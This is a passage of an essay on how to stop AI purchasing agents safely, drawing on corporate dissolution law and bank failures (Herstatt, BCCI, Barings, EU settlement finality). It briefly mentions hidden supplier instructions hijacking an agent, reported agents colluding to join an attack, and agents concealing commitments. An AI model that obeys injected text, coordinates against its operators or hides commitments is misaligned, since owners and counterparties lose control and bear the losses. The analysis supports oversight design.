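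The definition of an incident also excludes actions that an attacker caused by hiding instructions in something the agent read. If a supplier hid an instruction in a quote that led the purchasing agent to sign a bad contract, this would not count as a control incident, but the owner would still have to end the contract. The definition does cover unauthorised financial transactions, but the clean-up steps mostly concern computers and credentials, so they offer her little help with a lease.

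### Stand-down drills

*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, proposes that organisations test a stop before they give agents any access to their systems. In a stand-down drill, somebody tells an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The drill has to include agents working as a team. METR found that in July roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were communicating, and about 700 of them joined an attack.

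Shutdown drills that test agents together would help even a small firm. If its invoicing agent automatically pays whatever the purchasing agent has agreed to, it will keep paying any rent that agent agreed to, even after the purchasing agent is stopped. Testing each agent alone wouldn't reveal this.

However, the purchasing agent could pass the drill on day 10 with twenty pallets still on the way, because the drill tests access and activity but not commitments. The owner could extend it by having the agent make ten harmless test commitments, such as a small order with a cooperative supplier or a timer that does nothing. She would then stop the agent, give her staff only the records and ask them to list every commitment still in force.

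The result would also let her estimate roughly how many commitments the staff had missed. Suppose they find seven of the ten test commitments and 14 real ones. If the real ones are as easy to find as the tests, the staff have found about 70% of them, so there are about 14 / 0.7 = 20 in total and about six are still missing. Real commitments are likely to be harder to find, especially any that the agent has concealed, so six is probably too low.

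## How the law winds up companies, banks and agents' authority

The firm's staff may keep finding the purchasing agent's commitments for months after the owner stops the agent. Lawmakers have long dealt with a similar problem, because companies and banks also stop while people still rely on them. Their methods include winding down, halting in place, cancelling and undoing, and several bank failures show how much harm the wrong method can do.

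### Dissolving a company

Dissolution is the legal act that ends a company. In Delaware, where many large US companies register, the board usually proposes it and the holders of a majority of the shares approve it. The company then files a certificate with the state.

Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, the company continues to exist for three years after that date, or longer if the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, allows it. During this time it can sue and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay what it owes and give anything left to its shareholders, but it can't continue its old business. In *In re Citadel Industries, Inc*, the court explained that a dissolved company may do what is necessary to conclude its former affairs.

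This rule for winding down would suit the purchasing agent fairly well. The agent could finish the database move but couldn't renew the standing order. Taking five more pallets while staff looked for another supplier would be harder to classify, because it would be a new purchase made to end an old arrangement smoothly.

The code also sets out a procedure for finding and paying the people the company owes:

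1. The company writes to everyone it knows has a claim and publishes a notice in a newspaper once a week for two weeks. It must allow at least 60 days for claims to arrive.
2. It can reject a claim within 90 days of receiving it. The claimant then has 120 days to sue.
3. Some contracts create claims that aren't due yet or depend on a future event. The company offers these claimants security, which is something of value set aside to pay them if the claim becomes due.
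4. It asks the court how much to set aside for other claims, including ones that nobody has made yet but that are likely to emerge within five years. The court can extend this period to ten.
5. It pays or provides for the claims. If it can't afford them all, it follows their legal priority and shares the money proportionally among claims of equal rank.
6. It gives the shareholders what remains, but not until at least 150 days after it last rejected a claim.

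For example, if the last claim arrives on day 60 and the company rejects it on day 90, the claimant can sue until day 210, and the company can't pay its shareholders before day 240. If the company has $60,000 and owes two claimants of equal rank $50,000 and $100,000, they get $20,000 and $40,000.

Companies can skip this procedure, but they must then adopt a plan within the three years for paying the claims against them. The plan has to cover claims likely to emerge within ten years.

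Suppose the purchasing agent's firm were a Delaware company and dissolved itself on day 10. The landlord would have a claim under the warehouse lease that wasn't due yet, so the firm might offer him four months' rent as security. If he didn't reject the offer within 120 days, he couldn't claim more than that, even if the warehouse stood empty for eleven months.

Setting aside money for claims that nobody has made yet is the most useful idea here for an AI agent. In the stand-down drill, the staff overlooked an estimated six commitments. If a typical one costs the firm $300, the owner could set aside at least $1,800 for them.

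### Incentives for the people winding up

Shareholders receive whatever the company doesn't pay to anyone else, so the directors they elect have a reason to underpay claimants. The code counters this by protecting directors from personal liability to claimants if they follow the rules. Shareholders may also have to return money, up to their share of the claim or the amount they received, whichever is less. A shareholder with a tenth of the shares who received $5,000 would owe at most $2,000 towards a later claim of $20,000, and at most $5,000 towards one of $100,000.

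Protecting directors who follow a procedure is similar to rewarding an agent for a short list of acts. The directors can finish without satisfying every claimant, so they have no reason to keep the company alive indefinitely. The weakness is also similar, since directors could follow every step and still set aside too little for someone who hasn't yet discovered an injury. The procedure therefore involves a court, which can appoint a guardian to represent people whose claims are still unknown. When the purchasing agent winds down, nobody represents the customers with allergies unless the owner thinks of them.

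### When a court replaces the directors

By default, the company's own directors wind it up. But the Court of Chancery can appoint one or more of them as trustees, or other people as receivers, if a creditor, shareholder, director or anyone else who shows good cause asks it to. They can ask at any time. The trustees or receivers can collect debts, bring lawsuits and hire their own agents for as long as the court thinks necessary.

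The court can also revoke a company's charter, and appoint trustees or receivers to wind it up, if the state's attorney general shows that the company has abused or misused its powers. This is the closest equivalent to the owner's "halt" command, while a voluntary dissolution is more like "retire". Even after a revocation, the code doesn't require the court to exclude the old directors.

Krafft-Murphy, a plastering company that had begun installing sprayed asbestos decades earlier, dissolved in 1999. Claimants later sought a receiver for it, and the dispute reached the Delaware Supreme Court in *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013). According to Stigi and Hill's summary, the court held that once a company's winding-up period ends, it can act only through a court-appointed trustee or receiver. The court also found no general deadline for outsiders' claims in the relevant sections of Delaware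 law, so a dissolved company can remain liable for asbestos for decades.

In an earlier case, the Delaware Court of Chancery described the three years as the legislature's balance between competing policies. It refused to let someone use a receiver to get around the limit when the company had no assets left. A deadline for the company's own activity therefore doesn't determine when the effects of that activity end. Likewise, the purchasing agent's three-hour deadline ends its access but not the lease.

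A company can revoke its dissolution within the three years, or any extension the court has allowed, under the Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter*. The owner can similarly reverse the purchasing agent's shutdown if she keeps a copy of its settings.

The comparison has two main weaknesses, which are that the purchasing agent owns nothing and that the firm, not the agent, owes the rent. A company owns property and owes its own debts, so it has to survive long enough to pay them. The landlord doesn't need the agent to continue, because the firm will still be in business after the agent stops. An agent that ran a shop through a separate company would be closer to the legal model, because ending the company along with the agent could leave the landlord with too little money to claim from.

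Company law is also slow. Sixty days is a reasonable time for a creditor to answer a letter, but the nightly script would run sixty times in that period. A court can replace a misbehaving director because directors usually do harm slowly enough for someone to apply to a court first.

### Herstatt and the half-finished trade

Regulators can stop a bank much faster, and the best-known example came close to halting in place. On 26 June 1974, the German banking supervisor withdrew the licence of Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank with large losses from currency trading, and ordered it into liquidation. The bank stopped business at 3.30 pm Frankfurt time, after Germany's interbank payment system had closed for the day.

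In Germany this looked like a safe time to stop, but it was 10.30 am in New York. Several banks had already paid Herstatt Deutsche marks that day for dollars they had not yet received. Herstatt's correspondent in New York, the bank that handled its dollar payments, now suspended all outgoing payments from Herstatt's account. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Settlement Risk in Foreign Exchange Transactions* (1996), a report by a committee of central banks, this meant Herstatt's trading partners could lose everything they had paid.

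The timing matters because a bank usually loses much less if the other side fails before any money has changed hands. Suppose a bank has agreed to buy $1 million from Herstatt for marks, and the dollar has since risen 1% against the mark. If Herstatt fails before either side has paid, the bank has to buy its dollars elsewhere, which costs it an extra $10,000. If the bank has already paid its marks but not received its dollars, it could lose the whole $1 million.

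The purchasing agent could create the same exposure by prepaying for 30 pallets. If it is stopped on day 10, the firm might have paid for goods that the supplier has yet to deliver. But the firm still exists and can demand the pallets, whereas the banks had a claim only on a failed bank.

The supervisor may have had little choice. The central banks' report explains that a regulator who discovers serious losses may have to act at once to protect depositors, stop an insolvent bank from trading or prevent a run. In 1996, the large payment systems of the major currencies were never all closed at the same time on a weekday, so no weekday stop could have been safe for every currency. An agent whose owner has suppliers in several time zones may likewise always be halfway through something.

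### Payments that banks could take back

Herstatt was only Germany's 35th biggest bank, but its failure disrupted payments in several countries. *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (Norman, 2015) describes how New York banks then held back their own payments until the relevant accounts had enough money in them. This almost froze the city's clearing system, which stayed open until 1 am on two or three consecutive days.

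On 1 July, New York's banks adopted a rule that let them recall a payment until the morning of the next business day, so they could undo it if another bank failed overnight. The rule kept their own system working, but nobody receiving a payment from New York could rely on it until the next day.

London's clearing banks refused to accept payments that depended on a New York payment arriving. On 16 July the chairman of their committee asked New York to abandon the rule, and Dutch banks complained a week later. Schroders, a London bank, told the Bank of England that borrowing money for six months now took half a day instead of five minutes, and blamed Herstatt. A smaller bank reported that some of its usual partners had stopped trading currencies with it.

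Early in July, banks were recalling only two or three payments a day, all from small banks. The rule did most of its damage by creating uncertainty, rather than through actual recalls. Measures of reversibility don't capture this drawback of letting actions be undone. If every supplier knew that the firm could cancel any order its agent had placed until the next morning, the owner would be safer after a stop, but the suppliers would wait a day before loading their lorries.

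*Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann, Lovell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the disruption eased only after major central banks indicated that they would lend enough to keep payments moving. Norman warns that such disruption could happen again. Some banks delayed payments in Britain's main payment system in October 2008, just before the government rescued two large banks. If governments stop rescuing banks, he expects surviving banks to hold back payments when one fails, and he advises the authorities to warn people that some disruption is likely.

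### Cancelling one half of a trade

Cancelling everything that hasn't happened yet can cause a Herstatt loss, just as undoing payments can. On 5 July 1991, a court in Luxembourg appointed a liquidator for BCCI, an international bank. Luxembourg's courts could do this only during business hours, so regulators couldn't wait for the weekend.

A London institution was due to exchange pounds for BCCI's dollars that day, and it paid its pounds. BCCI had already instructed its New York correspondent to pay the dollars, but a credit limit held the payment in a queue for most of the day. Shortly before 4 pm in New York, after a message from BCCI's liquidators, the correspondent cancelled the payment, and the London institution lost everything it had paid.

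The payment still waiting in the correspondent's queue was the second half of the London institution's trade, and the first half was already complete. A rule that cancels an agent's unexecuted orders can also leave trades half finished if it treats each order separately. If a supplier has delivered ten pallets and the firm's payment is still in a queue, cancelling every queued payment leaves the supplier unpaid.

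The credit limit existed to reduce risk inside the New York payment system. The central banks' report concludes that without the limit, the London institution would almost certainly have avoided its loss. A safeguard that works well for one system can therefore leave someone outside it with a half-completed transaction.

### Knowing what is still open

The 1996 report also found that many banks didn't know how much money they had at risk. It surveyed about 80 banks and found that a trade typically stayed exposed for at least one or two business days, and that a bank could need another day or two to confirm that it had been paid. A bank's exposure could reach three days' worth of trades, which might be more than its capital.

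To measure the exposure, the report gave each trade one of five statuses. They work just as well for purchases:

| Status | A currency trade | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable | The bank can still cancel its payment without anyone's consent | An invoice payment scheduled for tomorrow |
| Irrevocable | The bank can't cancel its payment alone, and the other currency isn't due yet | A deposit on goods due next week |
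| Uncertain | The other currency is due, but the bank doesn't know whether it has come | Prepaid goods due this morning that nobody has looked for |
| Failed | The bank knows that the other currency hasn't come | Prepaid goods that the supplier didn't send |
| Settled | The bank knows that it has the other currency | Goods in the storeroom |

The minimum exposure is the total of the irrevocable and failed trades. The maximum also includes the uncertain ones. If the firm has paid $2,000 for goods that aren't due yet, $500 for goods that didn't arrive and $1,500 for goods that may have arrived but that nobody has checked, it has between $2,500 and $4,000 at risk. Checking the storeroom can narrow that range.

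The statuses also suggest that, after a stop, staff should look first at whatever is still revocable, because the chance to cancel it will expire. The report found that many banks had made cancelling harder by automating their payments for speed. Once an automatic process had started, a bank might be unable to cancel a payment even before the day it was due, and might then have to pay for currency it knew it wouldn't receive.

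The method needs a complete list of trades, which a firm whose agent kept poor notes may not have.

### Exchanging both sides at once

The lasting answer to Herstatt was to change how banks exchange currencies so that a shutdown can't come between the two payments. In a payment-versus-payment system, the final transfer of one currency happens only if the final transfer of the other does too. If a bank fails before the exchange, it has neither paid nor received anything. Banks launched the largest such system, CLS, in 2002, and it now handles 18 currencies.

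Central banks had used a slower version of the idea in 1990, when the Drexel Burnham Lambert group collapsed. One of its London subsidiaries was still solvent, but neither it nor its trading partners wanted to pay first. The Bank of England stepped in:

1. A trading partner paid the currency it owed into an account in the Bank's name.
2. The Bank told the Drexel subsidiary that the money had arrived.
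3. The subsidiary paid the other currency directly to the trading partner.
4. The partner confirmed this, and the Bank released the original payment to the subsidiary.

The arrangement stayed open for a week. The winding down worked because a neutral institution held the money, the subsidiary's staff kept working, its parent company supplied the cash and there were few trades to settle. The owner of the purchasing agent could use a similar arrangement to end the lease, with a lawyer holding her payment until the landlord has signed the release.

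Simultaneous exchange removes the risk, but banks don't always use it. Conway and colleagues found that banks settled about $14 trillion of currency obligations on an average day in April 2025, and only 36% went through payment-versus-payment systems. Another 54% used methods that reduce the risk, such as adding up the trades between two banks and paying only the difference. The remaining 10%, or $1.4 trillion a day, had no protection, usually because the trading partner had no access to a suitable system or the system didn't accept the currencies or the type of trade.

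Simultaneous exchange does not prevent every loss. A bank whose partner fails before the exchange keeps its money but may have to buy the other currency at short notice and at a worse price. A purchasing agent that paid for packaging only on delivery would never lose a deposit, but if it stopped before the delivery, the firm could still run out. The method also does not suit contracts performed over time, such as a year's warehouse lease, which no single exchange can complete.

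### The zero-hour rule

Some countries' insolvency laws included a zero-hour rule, which the ECB's *Payments and markets glossary* defines as making a failed institution's transactions ineffective back to midnight on the day of its insolvency. If a bank failed at 3 pm, the payments it had made at 9 am would lose legal effect. The rule presumably avoids arguments about the exact hour of failure and prevents creditors paid in the last few hours from gaining an advantage over the rest.

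The trouble comes from payments that depend on one another. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 100 million, B owes Bank C 100 million, and C owes A 90 million. A payment system can net these debts so that A pays 10 million, C receives 10 million and B pays nothing. If A then fails and the law cancels all its transactions since midnight, B still owes C 100 million but no longer gets anything from A. B did nothing wrong, but it now needs 100 million by the end of the day. If it can't find the money, the loss spreads to C.

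Something similar nearly happened in 1995 without a zero-hour rule. Two days before the British bank Barings went into administration, another bank sent a small payment to Barings' correspondent through the clearing system for the ECU, the European currency unit that preceded the euro. The sender tried to cancel the payment, but the system's rules didn't allow it. On the day of settlement, the sender owed the system money, and settlement could go ahead only if it agreed to borrow enough to pay.

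If it had refused, the system would have had to unwind the day's payments between all 45 member banks. They came to more than 50 billion ECU, and less than 1% of them involved Barings. Restoring a full backup of a firm's computers to reverse one change carries the same risk of undoing unrelated ones.

### The EU's protection for payments

The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), known as the Settlement Finality Directive, chose certainty over undoing. It covers payment and securities systems that member states have registered for this protection. Its recitals, which EU Monitor's *Directive 1998/26* reproduces, give the reason, which is that making settlement final reduces the risk of one failure spreading through the financial system. The main rules are:

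- A payment order that enters the system before the insolvency proceedings open is binding, even on third parties.
- The system's own rules fix a moment after which nobody can revoke an order.
- Proceedings open at the moment when the court or authority hands down its decision, not at the previous midnight.
- Insolvency has no retroactive effect on a participant's rights and obligations in the system.
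- No law for setting aside earlier contracts can unwind a calculation of net debts.

These rules protect an order from the moment it enters the system, before the money has moved. The directive also allows member states to let the money in a failed participant's account be used to meet its obligations on the day of the failure. A similar exception would be useful in any rule that freezes an agent's access. If the owner blocks the purchasing agent's payment card at noon, the supplier who delivered a pallet that morning may go unpaid through no fault of its own.

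A bank's failure can still hurt people under the directive, which may even make a loss permanent. A bank that sent money to a failing partner can't get the payment back just because the partner failed an hour later. Legislators accepted this to keep the loss from spreading to banks that had never dealt with the partner.

An AI agent's dealings rarely have the clear boundaries of a payment system, which has an operator, known members and a rule for when an order becomes final. A supplier who reads a purchasing agent's email may start buying materials that afternoon or the next week, and nobody else can tell when. The agent could remove this uncertainty by agreeing, when it places the order, that the firm can cancel each pallet until 5 pm on the day before delivery. If the agent were then stopped at noon on day 10, the owner would know that she could still cancel the pallet due on day 11.

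That moment is hard to define even for regulated systems. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission reported that member states differ on when an order becomes irrevocable, which causes particular problems for payments that pass through several systems. It also said the directive's definitions may not clearly cover assets recorded on blockchains. The Commission wants to replace the directive with a regulation that applies in the same form in every member state, though its 2023 review found that the directive worked well. The regulation was still a proposal in April 2026, when the derivatives industry association ISDA (2026) commented on it.

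### Authority after the stop

Stopping an agent should also end its authority to bind the firm. But other people can't see that happen, and the agent's messages may reach them after the stop, as with the queued reservation that Zhu and Wang describe. Recipients may have no reason to doubt these messages.

A Delaware company's registered agent receives legal papers on its behalf. When the company's dissolution takes effect, the agent's authority ends, except for papers already received. The company must appoint the state's Secretary of State to receive later papers, and it can't withdraw the appointment. The Secretary of State forwards the papers to the company, so people with claims can still deliver them after the agent's authority ends.

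The purchasing agent needs the same kind of successor. The freight comparison, a supplier's question about a delivery or the landlord's reminder about the lease may arrive in its mailbox after it stops. The owner should have those messages forwarded to a member of staff, and a restarted agent shouldn't be able to change where they go.

A message that the agent sent itself is more difficult, and the Settlement Finality Directive has a rule for something similar. A payment order that enters a payment system after insolvency proceedings have opened can still be binding if the system carries it out on the same business day and the operator proves that, when the order became irrevocable, the operator neither knew nor had reason to know about the proceedings. The rule protects people who reasonably rely on an order.

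Suppose that on day 10 the lease is still unsigned. The owner stops the agent at 2 pm, but its acceptance is already in a queue and reaches the landlord at 2.05, and he then turns away another tenant. The directive doesn't cover leases, and whether the firm owes him rent would depend on the contract and agency law that applies to the warehouse. But the directive's test suggests a reasonable way to divide the loss.

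The landlord couldn't have known about the stop, whereas the owner chose the agent and could have told him. But if the firm were bound by everything the agent's programs sent after a stop, the owner could never be sure that stopping it had ended her risk. Under a test based on what the landlord knew or should have known, she can end the risk by telling people. A phone call to the landlord at 2.01 would be enough, so the people an agent has dealt with should be notified in the first minutes of a stop, starting with those whose contracts would cost the most.

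She can only call the people she knows about. A dissolved company has the same problem with unknown creditors, so it publishes a notice in a newspaper, but a landlord is unlikely to read one before answering an email. It would be better if the agent's messages linked to a page showing whether it still has authority to act for the firm. The agent should have no way to change what that page shows. A landlord who signed without checking the page would then find it harder to argue that he had no reason to know about the stop.

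This helps only with commitments the agent makes after the stop. In the original example, the agent has already signed the lease by day 10, and revoking its authority then doesn't change the authority it had when it signed.
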